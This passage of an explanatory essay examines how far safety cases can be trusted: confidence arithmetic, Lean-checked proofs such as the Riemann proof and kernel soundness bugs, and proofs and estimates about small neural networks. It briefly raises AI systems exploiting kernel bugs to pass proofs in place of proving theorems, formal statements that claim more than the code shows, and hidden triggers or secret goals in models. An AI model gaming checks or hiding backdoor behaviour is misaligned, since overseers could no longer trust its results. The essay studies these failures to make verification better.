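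Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox has the same structure. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. The paradox comes from combining two rules. The first is that a person may believe anything that is probable enough, and the second is that a person who reasonably believes several things may believe all of them together. Kyburg gave up the second rule. Another solution is to drop the first and speak only of degrees of belief. A person can then consistently be 99% sure of each of 100 statements and 37% sure that all of them are true.

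Either way, ten specialists can each honestly approve a chapter of a safety case without anybody having good reason to approve the conclusion. A historian can admit in a preface that the book probably contains a mistake, because a history book with one wrong date is still a good book. But if a safety case needs every one of its claims, the same admission would mean withdrawing its conclusion.

### Putting a number on a safety case

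Since the 1990s, safety researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these methods for NASA. Where a method came with a suitable example, they reproduced it and altered it to see whether the result still made sense. They found counterexamples to all nine methods they could test this way. The other three had no suitable example.

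One of the counterexamples has 21 hazards. When the evidence about all of them was good, the method gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that the engineers had dealt with every hazard. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that the engineers had not dealt with it, the score fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, which changed nothing about the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. Another method gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when analysts were almost certain their list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when their confidence in the list was 0.1%.

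The evidence for the methods was thin. It included one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no good reason to rely on any of the methods when deciding whether to deploy a critical system. They expected some defenders to reply that a method can be useful even if it fails in unusual cases, and answered that showing this would require studies of typical analysts working on typical arguments.

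Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, accepted much of the criticism. They noted, for example, that some methods wrongly give a conclusion credit for possibly being true even when a necessary premise is false. Their own method calculates the lowest confidence that the argument justifies, and gave sensible results on the altered examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have judged every step to be sound. A reviewer with almost no confidence in the list of hazards would then reject the case before doing any arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use, though their earlier method included both. These formulas give very low confidence figures for any large case and take little account of how the case is built.

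Both replies deal with the arithmetic better than with the lack of evidence. Neither answers what Graydon and Holloway also wanted to know: whether different analysts would get similar numbers from the same argument, and whether systems with low numbers went on to have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule also requires somebody to judge the whole argument sound before the calculation starts, which is the task that is too big for one person.

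Researchers are still proposing new methods. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) keep separate figures for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and use different rules for joint, alternative and overlapping support. By their standard formula, M's 200 failed attempts to enter the practice network would give 99% belief and 1% uncertainty. The analyst has to judge separately whether that network resembles a real one, and enter that judgement for the step from the test to the claim.

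### An attempt for frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the earlier version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method to part of a published template for a safety case on cyberattacks. The claim in that part is that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to spot the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within five more days, and the company to shut the system down within one day after that. The argument also includes four statements that the evidence and the claims connect as they should.

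That makes seven probabilities. With illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims given their evidence, the product was about 20% and the lower limit was zero. To be 95% confident in this one part of the case, a reviewer would need about 99.3% for each of the seven.

Some of the probabilities are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting these from a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing experts such as economists and policy analysts. They first tested it on 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended, and the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

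The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to hold up. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. If the eight were independent, the chance that none held up would be about 1 in 3,700, although Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to deal with most of the defeaters. Repeated runs of the panel gave similar answers, which they count as an advantage. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate people.

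Barrett and colleagues also found that a more thorough case tends to get a lower score, because each extra claim adds some doubt. The company that makes M could raise its score by leaving out line 4 and assuming, without saying so, that nobody will make M more capable. The case would then look more certain but have a larger trusted base.

They still recommend the exercise, mostly because working out the numbers shows a developer which doubts to investigate first. These are the doubts that are likely to prove correct, would weaken the case most and take the least effort to settle. They also want people outside the company to look for reasons the argument might fail, since its own staff have reasons to want the case to succeed. They leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that a catastrophic risk would require, though independent lines of argument might raise the figures.

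## What proof assistants leave for a person to read

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of 17 million lines about a day after its release, though nobody had read it. They accepted it because computers had checked all of it, and what the computers could not check was short enough for people to read. One bad step among those the proof relied on could have ruined it. If human reviewers had checked it so carefully that each line had only a one in a million chance of containing an error, they should still have expected about 17 errors. If errors were independent, the chance of no errors would have been about 1 in 24 million.

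### How a kernel takes over the reading

In a proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes a proof in a language a computer can follow. Much of the proof consists of instructions such as "simplify both sides" or "go through all the cases", which large programs expand into a complete chain of elementary steps. Those programs may have bugs, but these do little harm because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished chain and accepts a step only if one of a fixed set of rules allows it.

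Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Programmers use types such as "whole number" and "text" to stop a program from dividing a word by three. In Lean, the type for "2 + 2 = 4" has an object in it, and the type for "2 + 2 = 5" is empty. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, works out the type of an object and compares it with the statement. This takes no insight and works the same way however long the proof is.

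A proof can also use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, all familiar from ordinary mathematics. If an author writes "sorry" where a proof should be, Lean records the gap as an extra axiom.

A person still has to read the list of axioms and the formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's language together with the definitions it depends on. The rest of the trusted base is Lean's logic, its kernel, and the compiler and computer used to run the kernel. The logic is probably the safest part. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results showing that the logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent.

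A mistake in the kernel is a more practical worry. Lean can export a finished proof to a plain data file that kernels written by other programmers can check, so a bad proof has to get past several kernels. The extra checks help less if the kernels share a weakness.

### Twenty work-years for one theorem

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to a dozen referees. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations, and the journal published it on that basis.

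Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The formal proof was far longer than the text the referees had struggled with, but nobody had to read it to believe the theorem.

AI has since taken over most of the writing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, over 13.4 million lines long, in 11 days. That is about as much as Hales's whole project every ten hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise a different proof of the theorem, checked the result and described it in *FLT* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The code compiled and proved the right statement. Mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from it, and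 Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem was true. The check needed more memory than Buzzard's own computer had, so he ran it on a machine that Anthropic lent him.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The release consisted almost entirely of 175,187 Lean files. In a short note, Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and said he had published only the Lean code because any written version would be unreadable.

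Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code that an AI system wrote, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, used these to judge the proof. Their answers appear in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
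2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people built the library without errors, and all got the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Code somewhere in the 17 million lines could have changed the meaning of a symbol or added an axiom. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file with nothing in it but the statement, drawing only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
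4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Several other kernels also accepted the proof. They ran on the exported file, where any malicious code in the original could not act.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted results as they came in. The table shows the status at 22:05 UTC on the day of release, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). A thread is one of the streams of work a computer runs in parallel.

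| Check | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiling all the modules | no errors | finished 16:43 |
| Official kernel, one module at a time | accepted all | finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda, an independent kernel | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own correctness | accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another independent kernel | accepted all modules, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit | finished about 21:55 |
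| Official kernel on the exported file | still running | one thread only |

The two communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC the next day.

The statement itself takes up two lines in Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

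Those two lines are short because Mathlib defines the zeta function, the complex numbers and everything beneath them elsewhere. Alpöge proved five theorems, including a more general version of the hypothesis. The exported file with only the five statements, without their proofs, has 51,692 declarations (individual definitions and theorems). That is about 3.5% of the number in the full proof, but still far too many for one person to read in a day. In practice, a reader trusts that Mathlib's contributors, more than 700 by Hales's count, got the definitions right. They wrote the definitions for their own purposes, before this proof existed. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore had no chance to word the statement to suit the proof.

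Sutherland also found a way to test the definitions. Other mathematicians had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if certain inequalities hold, and there was already Lean code for two of these results. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, says that for every whole number n,

sum of the divisors of n ≤ H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.83. KIberblick reports that Sutherland combined this code with Alpöge's proof to get formal proofs of both inequalities, and that these passed all the same checks. Somebody who has never heard of the zeta function can read the result and try it on a few numbers. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, the code and the proof would probably not have fitted together.

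Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an Anthropic product helped to test a proof by an Anthropic employee and an Anthropic model. This matters less because readers don't have to take the reported results on trust. Sutherland published the files, codes to confirm that a download matches them, and instructions for repeating the checks on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

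Most people will not do that. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, wrote a week before the Riemann proof that believing a result because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman accepts such results but would not claim to know they are true without studying them. That seems fair, though the authority is unusual because anyone with a large enough computer can test it. A single rejection by a sound kernel would have embarrassed everyone who signed the certificate.

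### Shortening a proof that was already certain

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems, word for word. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers had already tried to trim the original by deleting unused code, but this would have removed only about 8% of it, and their trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's team instead rewrote all of it. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and guides.

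The new version did not make the theorem any more certain. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the new version depends on the same three axioms as before and that six kernels accept it. People had relied on more or less the same kernels five days earlier, so the trusted base hardly changed.

Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and that the short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary one with 24 gigabytes of memory. Many more people can now repeat the check, so fewer have to rely on Sutherland and Rubinstein having done it properly.

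The short version also made it possible to imagine somebody reading the proof. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 years of full-time work and the short version about five weeks. Ten seconds is far too short for new mathematics, and following each line is not the same as understanding why the theorem is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages and derived the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proved outright. Eight days after the release, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, still described the proof as basically incomprehensible.

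Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters, but those who write formal proofs tend to care a lot. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, the whole value of a formal proof lies in what people can do with it afterwards. Their example is an AI-written proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The team that had been working on the same problem tried to clean up the code and found it easier to throw it away and start again. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained language models to shorten Lean proofs because a proof of thousands of lines can be correct and still teach a reader very little.

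### When the statement is long

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is wrong. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n ≥ 3. His Lean version makes this claim for all natural numbers a, b and c. It compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. Suppose an author tries to repair the statement by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0, but types "less than" by accident. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement no longer applies to any numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two. Checking that proof with other kernels would not reveal the mistake. Only a person, or another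 program that had been given the intended theorem, could notice that the statement is not Fermat's.

Someone who knows Lean can spot either error in two lines. Other statements require much more reading. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of the statement, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Reading 10,000 lines at ten seconds a line would take about 28 hours.

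Another case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups and whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of most of the "sporadic" groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

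A proof of the theorem is evidence that the code defines the groups correctly, but it can only rule out definitions that leave groups out. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. If a definition were too loose and let in groups that do not belong there, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

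| Formal statement | Lines to read beyond Mathlib |
| --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | none, and two lines within it |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 |

The formal statement may also differ from the theorem in the paper. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, many of them with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers solves a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but somebody who saw a paper with a successful Lean check could easily have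 assumed that the check covered the paper.

The written proof can differ from the formal one even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two proofs of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. They also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate mathematical prose in general, because working out what an ambiguous text means is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that OpenAI's result is correct. Both views can be right, because the kernel checked the Lean proof and not the paper.

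Errors of this kind are common even where writers try to avoid them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website that AI agents write, describes applying Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that the site cites. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. But when the agents compared the site's sentences with the code, they corrected thirteen that claimed more than the files proved and left twenty less urgent cases for later.

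### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with the help of AI. It was bogus, but it left no gaps and passed both the official kernel and nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement.

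Lean lets an author define a type with a parameter that nothing inside the type uses. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that in some definitions the kernel replaced such a type with a simpler one that lacked the parameter, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Lean's developers, whom de Moura leads, released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

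Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel ignored, but a different bug made it wrongly accept what Kumar's proof had put there. Other people had found and fixed that bug a week before, and the proof passed only because it had gone through an older copy of nanoda. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the proof triggered both bugs, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean4lean, the other main independent kernel, had the same fault as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design.

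Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who has spent decades on another proof assistant, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of independent kernels. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because a bad proof needed two separate bugs and an out-of-date program to get through. De Moura's argument is stronger here, since a copy of nanoda only a week newer would have rejected the proof. But the record Paulson describes is poor, and lean4lean shows how easily "independent" programs end up with the same flaw.

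The Collatz bug was one of several. A few days earlier the developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). In September they fixed three more after using AI to attack the kernel (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). The same month, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a fault outside the kernel, in the code that cuts up text, which made Lean show a tick beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had this fault, so a clean build alone would have been rather weak evidence.

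Until 2026, people had found very few such bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the increase to AI models that are good at finding them. AI systems also write more proofs, and longer ones, and some people worry that a system might look for a bug in the kernel because that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen one do so without being told to.

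The developers' main answer was to prove that a kernel works. Breitner first wrote a checker that justified each of its steps in ordinary set theory, but it was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, instead comes with a single proof that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a counterpart in set theory. Con-leche therefore can never accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

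This shrinks the trusted base but does not eliminate it. The proof is about con-leche's source code, so a bug in the compiler that turns this code into a running program could still introduce errors. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a kernel written in Rust, which has its own compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in the official kernel could matter here only if that proof happened to depend on it.

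Claude wrote con-leche and its proof of correctness under Breitner's close supervision. It also wrote most of the Riemann proof, which con-leche accepted in just over three minutes. Because Claude worked on both, a careful reviewer would question whether the check was independent. But nanoda and lean4lean, which other people wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof, which reduces this concern.

### A formal statement for a safety case

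In the six-line case for the model M, line 2 covers only well-defended networks, but line 1 is about offering M to everybody. Three specialists missed this mistake. If the company defined "safe enough" in Lean as "M will not break into any company's network in the next twelve months", and entered lines 2 and 4 as axioms, the kernel would reject the step to line 1 in a fraction of a second, because the axioms don't cover badly defended networks. The company could get the proof through by adding an axiom that nobody will use M against such a network, or by narrowing the definition of "safe enough". Either way, the weak point would be in the part that a person reads.

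The Riemann proof rests on three axioms, which are the same in nearly every Lean proof and which mathematicians have argued over for a century. The case for M would need a new list of axioms, such as "the test log is accurate" and "the forecast is right", and the kernel would accept them all without checking whether they are true. The reader would get a complete list of assumptions, which is more than a system card offers, but would be no closer to knowing whether to trust them.

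A developer can also keep adding axioms until the proof assistant accepts the proof. The false version of Fermat's theorem was exposed because nobody could have proved it, and adding axioms removes that protection. With enough axioms about the world, two may contradict each other without anyone noticing, and then line 1 follows whether or not M is dangerous.

Claims about ordinary software are better candidates for proof. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons turned out not to have run on 133 million conversations with contractors. A company could state exactly that no answer leaves its servers until a classifier has examined it, and try to prove this about the code that routes conversations. If the code exempted contractors, the proof would fail. If the statement covered only "customer conversations", a careful reader could ask whose conversations it left out. Somebody would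 still have to confirm that the servers run the code that the proof covers.

It would also help if somebody else wrote the statement first. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis was credible because the people who wrote it had nothing to gain from making it easy to prove. A regulator or standards body could likewise publish a definition of "a well-defended company network" before any developer has a model to release. Reasonable engineers would argue about the definition, but it would be only a page long, and every later safety case would have to use it.

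A published definition would not help with the parts of the case that nobody can state exactly, such as whether M has a dangerous goal. Narrower statements about the numbers that make up a model can be exact, such as that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Researchers have proved some of these statements for very small networks.

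## Short proofs about small neural networks

Some neural networks are small enough to run on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained networks to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them and counting the right answers proves exactly how accurate it is, and the record of the calculation is the proof. This proof is very long and doesn't explain why the network works. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who understood the network could prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

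The researchers trained 151 networks, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Each is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and 8,320 parameters (its adjustable numbers). On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

The networks all work in much the same way. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight and then takes a weighted average, a process called attention. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest number dominates the average and the network copies it into the answer. The other parts, such as those that track the order of the numbers, contribute almost nothing.

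### Fewer cases to check

Take the input 23, 5, 40, 12, and suppose somebody wants to prove that the network will not answer 39. Because the network averages, each number in the input adds to or subtracts from the support for 39 over 40, and the network can prefer 39 only if the total is above zero. Suppose that 40 and 12 together contribute −10, that 23 contributes 3 and that 5 contributes 1. Two simpler inputs then have these totals:

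- 23, 23, 40, 12: −10 + 3 + 3 = −4
- 5, 5, 40, 12: −10 + 1 + 1 = −8

The total for 23, 5, 40, 12 is −6, exactly halfway between them. If the network is right on both simpler inputs, it must also be right on the mixed one, and nobody has to run it. (The order of the numbers makes a slight difference in the real networks, so the proof assumes the worst order.)

The proof therefore needs to cover only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. There are about 87,000 of these, with a few variants of each. Working out shared parts of the calculation only once shortens the proof much further. The final proof is about four million times shorter than one that runs every input.

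An even shorter proof uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little weight. It makes one worst-case assumption about all of these smaller numbers together, and counts the network as wrong on any input where it can't show that the network is right. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations, rounded to a power of two. The table gives averages over the 151 networks and the time a person would need at one operation per second, without breaks.

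| Proof | Operations | Time by hand | Accuracy guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 4.5 million years | 99.92% |
| Use the averaging argument | 34 million | 13 months | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2.1 million | 24 days | 70.2% |

They tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simple explanation more closely.

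Understanding how a network works saves more computation as the number of inputs grows. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, testing every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The averaging proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy. It was only about sixteen times as long as the proof for the four-number task.

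A person still has to read the part of each proof that shows mathematically that the calculation can never give a figure above the true accuracy, whatever the network's parameters are. The explanation of how the network works only guides the choice of calculation, so it is not in the trusted base. If Gross and colleagues had misunderstood the network, their guarantee would have been lower but still true. In an ordinary safety case, a wrong explanation can lead to a false conclusion.

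### Errors that nobody can show to cancel

A short proof often treats parts of a network separately and then combines the results without tracking how the parts are related. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x and y be any numbers between −1 and 1. Then x + y is between −2 and 2, and so is x − y. Adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4. But the sum of x + y and x − y is 2x, which is between −2 and 2. The range from −4 to 4 is correct but twice as wide as necessary, because adding the ranges doesn't account for the same y appearing in both expressions.

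This gets worse with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the cruder method inside groups of layers and compared the resulting limits on a network's output with those from a better method. The limits differed by 2 to 6 with two groups of layers and by close to 800 with three.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in a single-layer network. Its attention scores depend on the product of four matrices, or grids of numbers. After they removed the main pattern from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In one network, they multiplied the four remainders together and found that the result could shift the score of one number relative to another by at most 1.85. That is fairly harmless, because the score rises by about 7 from each number to the next.

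But a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that multiplication. Using only the overall size of each matrix gave a limit of 2,732 on the shift. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so that limit is too loose to prove that the network favours large numbers at all. A cleverer method that also avoided the multiplication lowered the limit to 97, but it could guarantee an accuracy of only about 30%.

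Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation, at least for a human reader, of why small errors don't build up. If so, a network could be reliable without a short proof that it is. Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up in the same worst-case way when nobody knows how they are related.

### Proofs for larger models

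The proofs described so far were written by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to automate them. It builds partly on work by Wu and others, who found in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of how small networks combine mathematical symmetries gave a better guarantee with a proof of the same length.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. In principle, anyone with a model's crosscoder could turn that crosscoder into a proof. The main test was on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories.

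The proof works through the model layer by layer. The limit on the error at each layer is the previous limit multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, plus any new error the layer adds. If every layer could triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049. For the story-writing model as a whole, the limits were too loose to guarantee anything. They were informative only within certain single layers.

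Better explanations might tighten the limits, but researchers don't have them yet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field that reverse-engineers networks is still "largely a qualitative science". Gross and colleagues had already argued that it is hard to prove things about large models mostly because the models are hard to understand.

Another approach is to build networks that are easy to prove things about. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes a network's parameters directly from an exact description of the task, using simple numbers and few active units. One such network, which finds shortest paths, passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but the attempt to certify it revealed that it goes wrong once distances reach 4,097. The method has not produced a certificate for any transformer, and it works only for tasks that somebody can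 specify exactly.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Suppose a hundred small errors, each of size 1, are equally likely to push an answer up or down. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100, but if the errors are independent, the total will typically be around 10. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to use estimates of the typical total. It looks for heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. These estimate the behaviour but do not prove a limit on it. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the center's approach as an attempt to combine formal verification with the reverse-engineering of networks.

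The center has since adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, which is to predict a network's outputs better than by running it on random inputs. Its latest result, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, achieves this for a simple type of network with wide layers and random parameters, without running the network. The center compares this to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to handle training, which it expects to be much harder.

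Such estimates are attractive mainly because they might cover failures too rare for tests to find. A tester would need about three billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a billion runs. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the center gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team's experiments on rare outputs used transformers with one to four layers.

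One objection in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that a model secretly pursuing its own aims may perform just as well in training as an honest one. A useful explanation would have to include those aims while leaving out countless other details that also make no difference to performance. A commenter who had recently returned to the center replied that the center had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting ones. The center's new executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

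A reviewer also has to take more on trust with the estimates than with the proofs. The guarantee for the four-number networks holds even if the researchers misunderstood the networks. A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if it treats parts as unrelated when they work together, and a hidden trigger could depend on such parts.

### What existing tools can prove

Most proofs about larger networks establish a narrower claim, called local robustness, that no small change to one particular input can change the network's answer. The largest network in this year's main competition for verification tools is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The problems for this network range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image.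 Another set of problems uses image-classifying transformers with only about 70,000 parameters, because the team that proposed the set shrank the networks to make the problems manageable.

Some problems cover a wide range of input values, but mostly for networks with few inputs. One set, on aircraft collision avoidance, uses networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The tools can also have bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers and deducts fifteen times as many points for a wrong result as it awards for a right one.

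*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to trust the outside tools. The software defines a neural network inside Lean. An outside tool can search for a proof and export the numbers it finds, and a checker in Lean tests whether those numbers establish the claim.

Their clearest result is for a very simple network that recognises handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certified that 318 of those classifications would stay correct under any small change to the pixels. On 30 problems with a larger digit network, an outside tool found proofs for 13, while the methods available inside Lean found proofs for six.

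TorchLean can also describe modern language-model components, but describing a component exactly is much easier than proving how a model built from it will behave. Users must still trust that the graphics chips and fast software libraries calculate what the Lean definition specifies. TorchLean's exact model of computer arithmetic is also slow. One step in training a small controller took about 20 minutes with it, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software.

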